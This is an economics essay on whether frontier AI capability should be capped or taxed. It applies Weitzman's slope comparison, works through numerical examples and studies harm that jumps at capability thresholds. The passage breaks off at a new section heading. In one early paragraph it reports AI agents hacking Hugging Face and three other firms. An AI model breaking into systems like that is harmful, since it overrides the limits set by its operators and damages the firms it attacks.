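# How steeply expected harm rises near dangerous AI capability thresholds

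## The slope comparison and how it applies to AI

The slope comparison is a test from economics for choosing between a tax on a harmful activity and a cap on it. It comes from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which Stavins and Wagner (2022), in *Martin Weitzman*, count among the most frequently cited articles in environmental economics. Weitzman asked which one a regulator should choose when it does not know how much society will lose by giving the activity up. He found that a cap does better if the harm from each further unit of the activity rises faster than the cost of giving up each further unit, and a tax does better if that cost rises faster.

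The same choice arises for frontier artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Frontier capability is what those systems can do, treated as a quantity. More of it is worth a great deal to society but also raises expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes. Expected harm might jump at some level of capability, climb steeply but smoothly, or accumulate gradually. By Weitzman's reasoning, the shape of this rise helps determine whether governments should limit capability outright or charge for it and let developers choose the level. Writers on AI policy have begun to argue in these terms. For example, felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, favours caps for harms that arrive suddenly and taxes for harms that rise smoothly.

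### Harm that developers do not pay for

A company that trains a more capable system collects the revenue from it but does not bear all of the harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the European Union might investigate the developers OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and three other firms. The fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The harm from a break-in falls first on the hacked firm, and the developer pays for it only if a court or regulator requires it to. Even then, a cap set as a share of sales depends on the size of the company rather than the amount of damage.

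Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual argument that prices in an efficient market reflect what an activity costs society and so limit harmful activities, whereas a cost left out of the price discourages no one. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, list fraud, false information, political polarisation and financial instability among the external harms of AI. They also assume that developers are more optimistic about such harms than the rest of society, which would widen the gap between the costs developers consider and the costs to society. Without intervention, developers will increase capability beyond the point where the benefit of a further increase justifies its harm.

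A government can close the gap with a price instrument, a rule that sets a charge per unit and lets developers choose the quantity. The economist Arthur Pigou introduced the idea in 1920, and a tax set to match the harm of the next unit is called a Pigouvian tax. A government can instead use a quantity instrument, which fixes or limits the quantity and lets its cost vary. Examples include a ban above some level and tradeable permits, which J. H. Dales proposed for pollution in 1968. Under a permit scheme, the government fixes the total and polluters buy and sell shares of it. The European Union has run such a market for carbon emissions since 2005, and the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) presents it as a model for AI.

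### Why the choice matters only under uncertainty

A regulator who knows everything can get the same result by capping capability or by charging for it. Suppose that capability comes in units, that the next unit is worth 40 minus twice the level already reached, in billions of dollars, and that every unit does $10 billion of expected harm. Units are worth building until their value falls to $10 billion, which happens at level 15. The regulator can forbid anything above 15, or it can charge $10 billion per unit, in which case developers stop at 15 because the next unit would no longer bring in more than the charge. Both rules produce the same capability and the same harm, and the only difference is that the charge moves money from developers to the regulator.

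The correspondence is just as exact with tradeable permits. If the government issued permits for 15 units, competition among developers would drive the price of a permit to 10. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, credits W. David Montgomery with rigorously proving this equivalence in 1972. Weitzman pointed out that a regulator needs exactly the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, although economists sometimes recommend taxes on the ground that they require less.

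Now suppose the regulator is unsure how much capability is worth. It expects the next unit to be worth 40 minus twice the capability level, but the true figure may be 42 or 38 minus twice the level. A cap of 15 keeps capability at 15 in either case, but the last unit allowed is worth 12 or 8 instead of the expected 10. A tax of 10 keeps the value of the last unit at 10 in either case, but capability ends up at 16 or 14. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes the general point that each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain.

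The uncertainty Weitzman described is mostly a gap in information. He wrote that even the engineers closest to production could not say beforehand what the cheapest way to reach a given output would be, and that a central authority knows less than they do. This gap may well be wider in frontier AI than in most industries, since nobody can observe what a system is worth before it exists. Developers learn its worth as they build, and under a tax they act on what they learn. The regulator has to announce its rule beforehand and keep it at least until the next revision.

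### The two curves

On a graph with frontier capability on the horizontal axis and billions of dollars on the vertical axis, marginal damage (the extra expected harm from one more unit of capability) is a line that rises with slope b. If b is 3, each unit adds $3 billion more expected harm than the unit before it. The marginal value of capability is a line that falls with slope c, assuming each unit adds less value than the last.

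The falling line also shows the marginal cost of restraint, which is the value society loses by forgoing one more unit of capability. The first unit forgone, at the right end where nobody holds capability back, is the least valuable, and each further unit to the left is worth c more than the last. The marginal cost of restraint therefore rises with slope c. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, draw the same picture for pollution, with marginal damage rising in emissions and the marginal benefit of emitting falling.

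Capability has no natural unit, so the values of b and c depend on the scale used to measure it. Gan, for instance, uses an index that runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Stretching or shrinking such a scale uniformly multiplies b and c by the same factor, so the comparison between them doesn't change. A nonlinear change of scale, however, changes what a constant tax means. A constant charge for every doubling of some quantity becomes a smaller charge per unit as the quantity grows, so developers will respond to it differently than to a constant charge per unit. A cap at a particular level of ability is the same on any scale. The values of b and c are therefore settled only once the regulator has specified what it would charge for.

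### Deriving the formula

Call the level of capability at which the regulator expects marginal damage and marginal value to be equal the target, and call their common amount there p. Let x be the distance between actual capability and the target, positive above it and negative below. Let u be the shock: the amount by which the whole value line turns out to lie higher or lower than the regulator expected. The shock is zero on average and has variance s². Then, at distance x from the target,

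marginal damage = p + b·x

marginal value = p + u − c·x

The best cap the regulator can set in advance is at the target, because the shock is equally likely to push in either direction. Under this cap, x = 0 for any shock.

The best tax is p. Developers build until the next unit is worth exactly the tax, so p + u − c·x = p, which gives

x = u/c

A favourable shock pushes capability above the target by u/c and an unfavourable one pulls it below by the same distance. (A regulator that set the tax at some other level, p plus or minus d, would move average capability off the target and lose a further (b + c)d²/(2c²), so p is indeed the best it can do.)

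What remains is to ask whether society is better off at x = u/c than at x = 0. Moving a distance x changes total value by (p + u)x − c·x²/2 and total harm by p·x + b·x²/2. These are the areas under the two lines. Subtracting harm from value leaves

net gain = u·x − (b + c)x²/2

Putting in x = u/c gives u²/c − (b + c)u²/(2c²), which simplifies to u²(c − b)/(2c²). The average of u² is s². So, on average,

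the tax's advantage over the cap = s²(c − b)/(2c²)

The tax does better if the marginal cost of restraint is steeper than marginal damage, so that c exceeds b. If marginal damage is steeper, the result is negative and the cap does better. The variance s² affects the size of the advantage but not which rule does better.

The result equals s²/(2c) minus b·s²/(2c²). The first term is what society gains when capability rises if it turns out to be worth more and falls if it turns out to be worth less. The second term is the increase in average harm from this variation, which is greater where b is larger. Under the tax, capability varies around the target with variance s²/c². Average harm increases because each unit of capability does more harm than the one before, so overshooting the target by one unit adds more harm than undershooting by one unit removes.

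A regulator who could see the shock would pick the level where the two lines cross, at x = u/(b + c). The cap leaves the level unchanged, while the tax moves it too far, to x = u/c. Karp and Traeger draw the loss from each rule as a triangle on the graph. In the notation used here, the cap's expected loss is s²/(2(b + c)), and the tax's is (b/c)² times that. The tax's expected loss is therefore a quarter of the cap's if the marginal damage line is half as steep as the marginal cost of restraint, and twenty-five times the cap's if it is five times as steep.

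### The match with Weitzman's own equation

Weitzman wrote about a good, such as clean air, where the analysis above is about something harmful. In his set-up a quantity q of the good yields benefits B(q) at a cost C(q). He wrote B″ for the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit of clean air is worth less than the last, and C″ for the slope of marginal cost, which is positive. The variance of the shock to marginal cost is σ². His equation (20), which he called the fundamental result of the paper, gives the advantage of prices over quantities as

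Δ ≅ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

For AI, the good is restraint. Its benefit is the harm it avoids, and its cost is the capability given up. As restraint increases, the harm avoided by one more unit falls with slope b, because the most damaging units of capability are given up first, so B″ = −b. The cost of one more unit rises with slope c, so C″ = c. With s² in place of σ², the equation gives −b·s²/(2c²) + s²/(2c), which is again s²(c − b)/(2c²).

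Weitzman used this simpler notation in 2018. When a shock of θ makes reducing pollution more expensive, the firm reduces it by θ/c less than planned. This corresponds to capability rising by u/c. His model had two periods, and his result is the formula above summed over both.

### A worked example

In this example, the shock is plus or minus 2 billion dollars per unit with equal probability, so s² = 4. The table shows the average loss for three pairs of slopes, in billions of dollars, compared with a regulator who could see the shock.

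| c | b | Capability moves under the tax by | Ideal movement | Cap's loss | Tax's loss | Tax's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ±1 | ±0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | ±1 | ±0.17 | 0.17 | 4.17 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | ±4 | ±1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 | −4 |

With c = 2 and b = 1, the tax does better than the cap by 0.5. Letting capability move by one unit in line with its value is worth 1 on average, and the swings add 0.5 in harm. If b is 10 instead, the developers behave exactly as before, since they respond only to the tax and to their own gains. The swings now add 5 in harm, so the cap does better by 4.

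In the bottom row, marginal damage is back to its gentle slope of 1, and the cap still beats the tax by 4. When c is 0.5, one unit of capability is worth almost as much as the next, so a developer facing a tax close to that value is nearly indifferent between stopping early and going much further. A surprise of 2 billion dollars per unit then moves capability by 4 units, up from 1 before. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise Weitzman, small errors in the price cause large and undesirable fluctuations in quantity. A regulator therefore cannot choose between a cap and a tax on evidence about harm alone. Even if marginal damage rises slowly, a cap could do better if the value of each extra unit of capability hardly falls as capability grows.

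For a given c, a tax can beat a cap by at most s²/(2c), which happens when marginal damage is flat. The cap's lead over a tax, however, grows without bound as b grows, or as c shrinks toward zero while b stays positive. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, and that planners unsure of the slopes may reasonably lean toward the more conservative cap.

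He backed this with a second formula, for a regulator that does not know how strongly producers will respond to a price. If δ² is the variance of the response as a proportion of its average, the term with b grows by a factor of 1 + δ², and the other term does not change. When δ² = 1, meaning the typical error in predicting the response is as large as the response itself, the tax's advantage of 0.5 in the table's top row disappears. No government has ever taxed AI capability and observed how developers responded, so an error of that size does not seem far-fetched for AI.

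### Steepness and size

The formula includes the slope of the marginal damage line, b, but not its height, so greater harm does not by itself strengthen the case for a cap.

Two cases use the earlier figures, in which the next unit of capability is worth 40 minus twice the level, in billions of dollars. In the first, each unit does 10 billion dollars of expected harm. In the second, capability does no harm up to level 14, after which marginal damage rises by 10 billion dollars per unit. In both cases, the target level is 15 and the right tax is 10 billion dollars per unit. Total expected harm at the target is 150 billion dollars in the first case and 5 billion in the second. The tax is better by 1 billion dollars in the first case, despite the much larger harm, because marginal damage is flat. The cap is better by 4 billion in the second, because marginal damage rises steeply.

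If the constant damage triples to 30 per unit, the tax rises to 30 and capability falls from 15 to 5, but the tax's advantage over the cap is still 1 billion dollars. If each unit did more harm than any unit could ever be worth, the right level of capability would be zero, and a prohibitive tax would have the same effect as a cap at zero.

Climate policy is the standard real example of flat marginal damage. Few economists think the total harm from carbon dioxide is small, but the damage comes from the accumulated stock in the atmosphere, and any five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of it. One more tonne this year therefore does nearly the same harm whether the world emits somewhat more or somewhat less. Weitzman concluded in 2018 that marginal damage within such a period is very flat and that a tax has a strong advantage.

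The size of the harm affects the choice between a tax and a cap indirectly, which matters for AI because some of the harms under discussion are very large. Suppose a single catastrophe would cost 10,000 billion dollars, and each unit of capability adds 0.1 percentage points to its probability. Marginal damage is then 10 billion dollars at every level, so b is zero and a tax is the better choice, however large the total expected damage. If each unit instead adds 0.1 percentage points more than the unit before it, b is 10. With c at 2, a cap is better whenever the increments grow by more than 0.02 percentage points per unit. The cost of the catastrophe multiplies any curvature in the probability, so when the stakes are enormous, curvature too slight to measure can be enough to reverse the choice. The choice between a tax and a cap then depends on how the probability of disaster changes with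 capability.

### What the formula rests on

The derivation assumes that both lines are straight near the target and that the shock is too small to move far from it, which is why Weitzman presented his equation as a local approximation. A damage curve with a jump violates these assumptions and needs separate treatment. Large shocks can violate them too, and the equation may then understate the tax's advantage. *The Weitzman price corner* (Goodkind and Coggins, 2015) studies industries that respond to a tax by cutting pollution completely or not at all. It finds that when costs are very uncertain, accounting for these all-or-nothing responses favours the tax further, sometimes enough to overturn a recommendation for a cap.

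The table's bottom row shows how that can happen. There, the tax lets capability move 4 units above or below the target, and the cap is better by 4. But suppose developers cannot get more than 1 unit above the target before the rule comes up for revision, and will not fall more than 1 unit below it because they have already built that much. Capability then moves by at most 1 unit in either direction, and the tax is better by 1.25.

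Uncertainty about harm does not appear in the formula, which surprises many people because much of the debate over AI is about that uncertainty. Like Weitzman, Adar and Griffin (1976) concluded in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* that taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights all give the same expected result if only the damage is uncertain. Developers pay a tax that the regulator set beforehand rather than paying for the harm itself, so they do not react when the harm is larger or smaller than expected. Such a surprise makes the outcome better or worse under both rules, and the difference between the rules averages out to zero.

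Uncertainty about harm averages out only if surprises about harm are unrelated to surprises about value. Environmental economists had believed for two decades that uncertainty about benefits was irrelevant to the choice between a tax and a cap when Stavins (1996) challenged that belief in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, gives the corrected rule. Let λ be the extra harm per unit that comes, on average, with each extra dollar of value per unit. With many competing firms, a tax is better only if 1 − 2λ is greater than b/c. In the table's top row b/c is 0.5, so the tax is better only if λ is below 0.25, meaning that a unit of capability that proves a dollar more valuable than expected also proves, on average, less than 25 cents more harmful. If λ is above 0.5, the cap is better at any slope.

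For AI, a positive λ seems more natural than zero. An unexpectedly good method for finding software flaws is worth more to people who repair them and is also more dangerous in the hands of people who exploit them. Under a tax, developers would therefore expand most when expansion does the most harm. Karp and Traeger make a similar argument about climate policy. They accept that marginal damage from carbon is nearly flat but dispute that this makes taxes better. A breakthrough in clean technology lowers the cost of cutting emissions both now and for years to come. Lower future emissions mean that a tonne emitted today does less damage, so the cost and damage curves shift in the same direction. They find that, for plausible figures, this effect can make caps better than taxes.

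The formula also assumes that the cap always binds, meaning developers would exceed it if they could. In the example, unregulated developers would build to level 20, give or take a unit, so a cap of 15 always binds. A cap of 19.5 would have no effect when the shock is unfavourable, because developers would stop at 19 anyway. Karp notes that his ranking does not cover a quota set near the unregulated level, which would often not bind, or a tax so high that some firms stop emitting altogether. The cap in Europe's carbon market was too loose in its early years, when, according to the World Economic Forum, governments handed out too many permits and prices crashed.

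The comparison also assumes that the regulator sets a single number, a tax or a cap, and does not change it as new information arrives. Weitzman acknowledged that there is no deep reason for this restriction beyond simplicity. An ideal instruction would tell developers what to do in every possible state of the world, but he set it aside as too complicated to write and too hard to understand. He also observed that if a regulator could adjust its rule continually and producers responded at once, the choice between tax and cap would no longer matter.

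A tax whose rate rises with capability falls between one fixed number and a complete set of instructions. If the charge on each unit equals its expected marginal damage, p + b·x, developers stop where p + u − c·x = p + b·x, which gives the ideal response, x = u/(b + c). In the table's middle row, such a tax would do better than the cap by 0.17 billion dollars, while the flat tax would do worse than the cap by 4 billion. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, argues for such a schedule for carbon, or for a permit scheme that adjusts its quantity to produce the same price. The formula compares two simple rules, and a government that can run a more flexible rule can do better than both, although it would still have to know b to draw up the schedule.

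The derivation also assumes that, apart from the harm, a unit of capability is worth the same to its developer as to society. Developers may misjudge its value, perhaps because each believes that the winner of a race will take the whole market. Suppose this error has variance g² and is unrelated to the true shock. Developers act on the error under a tax but cannot under a cap, so the tax's advantage falls by g²(b + c)/(2c²). In the table's top row, an error variance of 1, a quarter of the variance of the true shock, cuts the advantage from 0.5 to about 0.13. Guerreiro and colleagues find a related problem with Pigouvian taxes on AI. In their model, developers suffer some of the external harm themselves, so the right tax depends on how much harm they already expect, which the regulator cannot observe.

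The other condition is that the regulator can measure the level of what it taxes, whereas enforcing a cap requires only knowing whether a system is over the limit. Weitzman remarked in a footnote that the price instrument may be at a severe disadvantage from the start where continuous measurement is hard and a pass-or-fail test is cheap. His example was pollution seeping into the ground from open-pit mines. Tests for dangerous AI abilities often resemble the pass-or-fail kind.

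A tax does better with several producers whose costs vary independently than with one, because the low-cost producers do more of the work and the separate cost surprises partly cancel out. With five such firms, Weitzman's extended formula gives the slope of marginal damage only a fifth of its usual weight against the tax, and the cap's lead of 4 in the table's middle row disappears. This argument applies poorly to frontier capability. It covers harms that add up across firms, as tonnes of sulphur dioxide do, but frontier capability is the level of the most capable systems, so four cautious laboratories do not offset a fifth that goes far past the target. Developers also use similar chips and methods, so their surprises are likely to be similar, and when surprises are identical the formula reverts to the single-firm version.

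*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extended the analysis to multiple jurisdictions that affect one another and act strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each can still choose between a tax and a cap using the original rule, by comparing the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost. A country that would suffer little of the steeply rising part of the harm could therefore be right, for its own interests, to choose a tax even when a cap would be better for the world as a whole.

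## When harm jumps at a known level of capability

A threshold is a level of capability at which expected harm rises abruptly. If a regulator knows where a threshold lies, a cap at that level keeps every developer on the safe side of it, however valuable capability turns out to be. A flat tax cannot guarantee this. A known threshold is therefore the most favourable case for a cap, but the slope formula does not work in this case.

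### Weitzman's kinks

Weitzman came close to this case when he discussed benefits that are "almost kinked" at the best level of output, where a regulator must avoid even small errors. His examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. A little more pollution can make a barely clean enough river unfit for swimming, but the same amount makes no difference to swimmers if the river is already too dirty. Weitzman thought that many more such cases arise in emergencies and natural disasters, and that it is unwise to "fool around" with prices in them.

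In a footnote he imagined a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. A government that ordered airlines and the military to provide them would waste money, because some could fly more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but nobody would know beforehand how many would come. Too few would be a disaster, and extra ones would be useless.

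His industrial example was a specialised ball bearing. If production falls short, the machines, workers and materials waiting for the bearings stand idle all along the line. If production runs over, the surplus goes into storage, which loses a little interest on the money tied up in it. This is a kink in the strict sense, because the loss grows continuously with the shortfall but its rate of growth changes suddenly where supply meets demand. A step is more extreme because total harm itself jumps, as it would if one last bit of pollution closed the river to swimmers.

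### Where the formula breaks down

Suppose capability does no harm up to level 8, passing level 8 causes $100 billion of harm, and going further adds none. One more unit of capability then does no extra harm at level 5 or at level 12. Marginal damage is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself, because all of the harm occurs at that single point.

A regulator that measured the slope of marginal damage at any capability level other than 8 would find that b is zero. If c is 1 and the shock has a variance of 4, the slope formula then favours a tax by 2 billion dollars. But the recommended tax would equal marginal damage, which is also zero, so the regulator would do nothing. Averaging across the jump doesn't give a slope to put into the formula either, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of width. The harm comes to 100 billion dollars per unit of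 capability if it is spread over one unit, and 200 billion if it is spread over half a unit.

Weitzman's condition that the shock be small also fails if capability under a tax could cross the threshold. Malcomson (1978) criticised the reliance on approximations. The note, *Prices vs. Quantities: A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations*, appeared in the journal that had published the original article, and Weitzman (1978) replied in the same volume.

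Other economists studied marginal cost and benefit curves that are not straight. Yohe (1975), in *A Comparison of Price Controls and Quantity Controls Under Uncertainty*, doubted that a shortage should carry the same weight as an equal surplus, as it does when marginal curves are straight. He added third-order terms so that shortages could count for more than surpluses, but found that this made the algebra much harder and yielded little new economic insight. Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman (2015), in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*, used marginal costs and benefits that change with the square of the quantity, and a shock that multiplies part of the cost. Their results largely supported Weitzman, but suggested that a price might bring net losses when uncertainty is large. In 2018, Weitzman judged that work on nonlinear curves had largely preserved his conclusion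 about slopes.

Yohe, Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman drew smooth curves, so their reassuring findings do not apply when harm jumps. With a jump, the only option is to work out what each rule does in every case and average the results.

### A worked example with a known threshold

The threshold is still 8 and the harm is still 100 billion dollars. Without regulation, developers would increase capability until another unit was worth nothing to them. The regulator is unsure where they would stop, and assigns that level a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Because c is 1, holding capability x units below the level developers would have chosen loses x²/2 billion dollars of value. The total loss from each rule is this lost value plus the expected harm.

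With no rule, developers pass level 8 in 84 percent of cases, so the expected loss is about 84 billion dollars.

A cap at 8 prevents the harm entirely. It costs nothing if developers would have stopped below 8, 2 billion dollars if they would have gone to 10, and 8 billion dollars if they would have gone to 12. The average cost is 3.85 billion dollars.

A flat tax of t lowers capability by t units in every case, because developers stop where the next unit is worth t instead of nothing. This costs t²/2, and the harm still occurs whenever developers would have gone beyond 8 + t without the tax. A tax of 2 lowers average capability to the threshold of 8, but half of all cases still lie above it, and the expected loss is 52 billion dollars. The best flat tax is about 5.3.

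| Rule | Average capability | Chance of passing 8 | Value lost (billion dollars) | Expected harm (billion dollars) | Total loss (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 84% | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| Cap at 8 | 7.8 | 0 | 3.85 | 0 | 3.85 |
| Flat tax of 5.3 | 4.7 | 5% | 14 | 5 | 19 |

The tax restrains developers too much in about 95 percent of cases. If they would have stopped at 7, which poses no danger, the tax still pushes them down to 1.7. In the other 5 percent, it restrains them too little. If they would have gone to 14, it brings them down only to 8.7, which is past the threshold. A higher tax would reduce these failures, but the benefits lost to extra restraint in all the other cases would outweigh the harm prevented.

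The cap, by contrast, is close to the best possible policy. A regulator that knew exactly what capability was worth would also stop developers at 8, unless passing the threshold was worth more to them than the 100 billion dollars of harm. That would happen only if developers would choose a level above 22 without regulation, which is six standard deviations above the average. The 3.85 billion dollars is the cost of avoiding the harm.

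The regulator also needs to know less to set the cap than to set the best flat tax. The cap requires knowing where the threshold lies and that the harm beyond it is large. The tax also requires knowing how far developers would otherwise go and how uncertain that is. Suppose developers would go to 12 on average, but the regulator believes the average is 10. The cap at 8 still prevents the harm, at a cost of $10 billion. The tax of 5.3 now fails to prevent it in about 26 percent of cases, and the total loss rises to about $40 billion. Misjudging the average this way seems likely for a technology whose value surprises even its developers.

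A cap still beats a flat tax if harm has a kink at the threshold instead of a jump. If capability is harmless up to 8 and each unit beyond that does 10 billion dollars of harm, a cap at 8 again loses 3.85 billion dollars. The best flat tax is about 3 and loses about 8.5 billion.

### How much the choice matters

Climate policy offers a test on a larger scale, since many people who worry about a climatic tipping point prefer firm limits on emissions. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, examined whether a threshold would justify that preference. He modified DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, in which economic activity releases greenhouse gases that warm the planet, and the warming reduces output. He used more than a thousand possible states of the world to represent uncertainty about thirteen parameters and the rate of economic growth. He searched for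 the carbon tax and the permit limit that did best on average over 50 years, assuming the government set the policy's whole path in advance and never revised it.

Pizer's main experiment was to vary the exponent on temperature in the damage function. The loss at three degrees of warming stays at about 1.3 percent of output whatever the exponent. With an exponent of 2, which makes damage quadratic, six degrees costs about 5 percent of output. With an exponent of 6, it costs about 45 percent. With an exponent of 12, warming does almost no damage below three degrees and destroys the economy well before six. The curve is still smooth, but it has come close to a step in a known place. (Pizer fixed the place deliberately, because not knowing it flattens the expected damage.)

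Under quadratic damages, the best tax gained 138 billion dollars over doing nothing and the best cap only 20 billion. Taxes kept their lead until the exponent reached 6. With an exponent of 12, either policy gained more than 34 trillion dollars, nearly half the value of the world's capital stock in 1995. The cap was ahead by a little over 600 billion, less than 2 percent of either policy's gain. Over the range Pizer tried, caps never beat taxes by more than 10 percent.

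The threat of catastrophe changed the strictness of the best policy far more than the choice between a tax and a cap. Under quadratic damages, the best tax rose from about 8 dollars per tonne of carbon in 2010 to 30 dollars in 2060. With a damage exponent of 12, it started at 35 dollars and rose past 500. The best cap held emissions roughly level only once the exponent reached about 8. Pizer inferred that people who call for stable emissions and accept the rest of the model must believe in a well-defined threshold beyond which catastrophe occurs.

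He gave two explanations for the small advantage of caps. One is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that any policy which manages it captures nearly all of the possible gain. The worked example shows the same pattern. With harm of 100 billion dollars, the cap reduces the expected loss by 80 billion, 23 percent more than the 65 billion reduction from the best flat tax. If the harm is 1,000 billion, the best flat tax rises to about 7.2 and its total loss to about 30 billion, while the cap's loss stays at 3.85 billion. Both rules then reduce the expected loss by more than 800 billion, and the cap's advantage falls to 3 percent, although in dollars it grows from 15 billion to 26 billion.

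The right measure depends on the decision. If a government can pass a tax now but a cap only after years of argument, the small percentage gap between them is a good reason to pass the tax. Pizer concluded roughly this, and added that differences in enforcement or in the use of tax revenue could easily outweigh a gap of a few percent. But if a government could pass either one just as easily, the fact that both are far better than nothing doesn't justify giving up 26 billion dollars.

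Pizer's other explanation is that a cap on emissions limits temperature only indirectly. Regulators can control emissions, but this precursor is only loosely tied to the warming that causes the harm. Nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere or how strongly the climate will respond to it. A government that wants to be confident of staying below three degrees must therefore set the cap low enough for the most sensitive climate it considers plausible. Like the flat tax, such a cap turns out to be stricter than necessary in most cases.

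A regulator that limits the computing power used to train AI systems is in a similar position, because computing power predicts capability only roughly. Suppose that both rules in the worked example act on a precursor like computing power, and that actual capability differs from the predicted level by an error with a standard deviation of 2. The best cap then falls from 8 to about 4.7 and loses about 21 billion dollars, compared with about 26 billion for the best flat tax and 76 billion for no rule. The cap was attractive mostly because it guaranteed a limit on capability, which it can no longer do. Its gain over having no rule is now only about 9 percent larger than the tax's, down from 23 percent when it controlled capability directly.

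A cap can also miss its target because producers do not comply exactly. *Towards a General Comparison of Price Controls and Quantity Controls under Uncertainty* (Yohe, 1978) considers producers who are ordered to supply a certain quantity and, despite their best efforts, supply somewhat more or less. These random misses bring no gain, unlike the variation in output under a price. Yohe showed that they strengthen the case for prices over caps, a result Pizer cites in support of his own.

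Pizer's model makes a tax look more effective because his simulations contained a finite number of states, so a high enough tax could prevent catastrophe even in the worst of them. He noted that a tax may not be able to guarantee this otherwise. In the worked example, no flat tax eliminates the risk, because there is always some chance that developers value capability enough to pay the tax and go past 8. His 10 percent limit on the advantage of a cap applies to that climate model. The advantage could be larger for AI if regulators can measure dangerous capability directly and if its value is hard to bound.

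### A tax that rises with the harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that the comparison is unfair to taxes. They see no good reason for Weitzman's restriction to a single tax rate, since governments already run income taxes whose rates rise with income. They favour the kind of schedule Kaplow later proposed for carbon. Under such a schedule, a developer's total tax at each level of capability would equal the expected harm.

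A regulator needs less information to design such a schedule than to set a flat tax or a cap. It must know the expected harm at each level of capability, but not what capability is worth to developers. Kaplow and Shavell add that uncertainty about the true harm is not a reason to prefer a cap, because a schedule based on expected harm still uses what developers know about their own costs.

A cap is a schedule of this kind, with no charge up to the limit and a prohibitive charge beyond it. The best schedule is therefore at least as good as the best cap. In 1978, Weitzman similarly treated prices and quantities as two special cases of a general payment schedule.

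The more steeply marginal damage rises, the less a rising tax can improve on a cap. On a smooth curve, the best cap falls short of the ideal by s²/(2(b + c)) on average, where s² is the shock variance and b is the slope of marginal damage. That shortfall is the most a more elaborate tax could recover. With the variance of 4 and c of 1 used here, it is 1 billion dollars when b is 1, 0.18 billion when b is 10, and 0.02 billion when b is 100.

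Kaplow and Shavell are right that Weitzman's flat tax is a weak alternative to a cap, but the stronger tax they propose, one equal to the harm, works almost exactly like a cap when harm jumps at a known threshold. It would charge nothing up to level 8 and 100 billion dollars to any developer that passed it. Developers would pass level 8 only if doing so was worth more than 100 billion dollars to them, which the worked example showed practically never happens. They stop at 8 whenever they would otherwise have gone further, just as they do under the cap, and the expected loss is the same 3.85 billion dollars.

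The stepped charge and the cap lead to different results if the harm is modest. With harm of 10 billion dollars, developers facing the stepped charge would pay it and pass the threshold in about 11 percent of cases. Society would benefit from these crossings, which a cap prevents, because the capability would be worth more than the harm. Allowing them would reduce the expected loss from 3.85 billion dollars to 3.3 billion.

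The same behaviour becomes dangerous if the harm is 100 billion dollars but a developer can lose only 10 billion before it goes bankrupt. The developer will then treat the charge as 10 billion, however high the legal charge is, and will again pass the threshold in about 11 percent of cases. The expected loss rises to about 13 billion dollars. A cap backed only by fines has the same weakness, which the government can avoid by enforcing the cap through refusing a licence or shutting down a system. For harms larger than any company could pay for, how the rule is enforced may matter more than whether it is called a tax or a cap.

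Kaplow and Shavell's argument is also more complicated when several firms cause the harm together, because each firm's tax rate should then depend on what all the others do, which no firm knows when it makes its own decision. They suggest that firms would learn to predict the rate after a few periods, or that the government could announce a rate and correct it as it observed the response. They also propose tradeable permits with different usage fees, in which the fee for each further permit equals the harm from that further unit. The 2010 paper *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* finds that, in this setting, a schedule whose price rises with each firm's pollution makes good use of firms' knowledge but raises the total cost of cutting pollution, because firms end up facing different prices for the last unit.

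Frontier capability avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on the most capable systems, not on a sum across firms. A regulator can apply the stepped charge to each developer's own systems. The suggestion that governments correct the rate over time works much less well for a threshold. It works for sulphur dioxide because a rate that is too low means somewhat dirtier air until the next revision. If passing a threshold once is enough to cause the harm, a rate that is too low may lead to that harm before governments can correct it.

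Some economists have defended caps even against taxes of any shape, using arguments that don't depend on a threshold. In these arguments, the regulator judges each rule by its worst case instead of its average. *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) shows that if the regulator knows which cost functions are possible but nothing about their probabilities, the best quantity policy is always at least as efficient as the best price.

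In *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, Kang (2026) lets the regulator choose any payment schedule, as Kaplow and Shavell wanted. The regulator knows how the cost of restraint may vary and what restraint is worth on average, but not how the two vary together. If a schedule lets an industry restrain itself less in some circumstances, those may be the circumstances in which the harm is greatest, and the extra restraint in all others would then achieve nothing. The regulator can protect against this only by requiring the same fixed quantity of restraint in every case.

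The result reverses, and a flat rate becomes the best policy, if the regulator knows that restraint tends to be most valuable when developers lose least by it. For AI, this would mean that capability is most dangerous when it is least valuable to developers, but the earlier example of methods for finding software flaws suggests the opposite.

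## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

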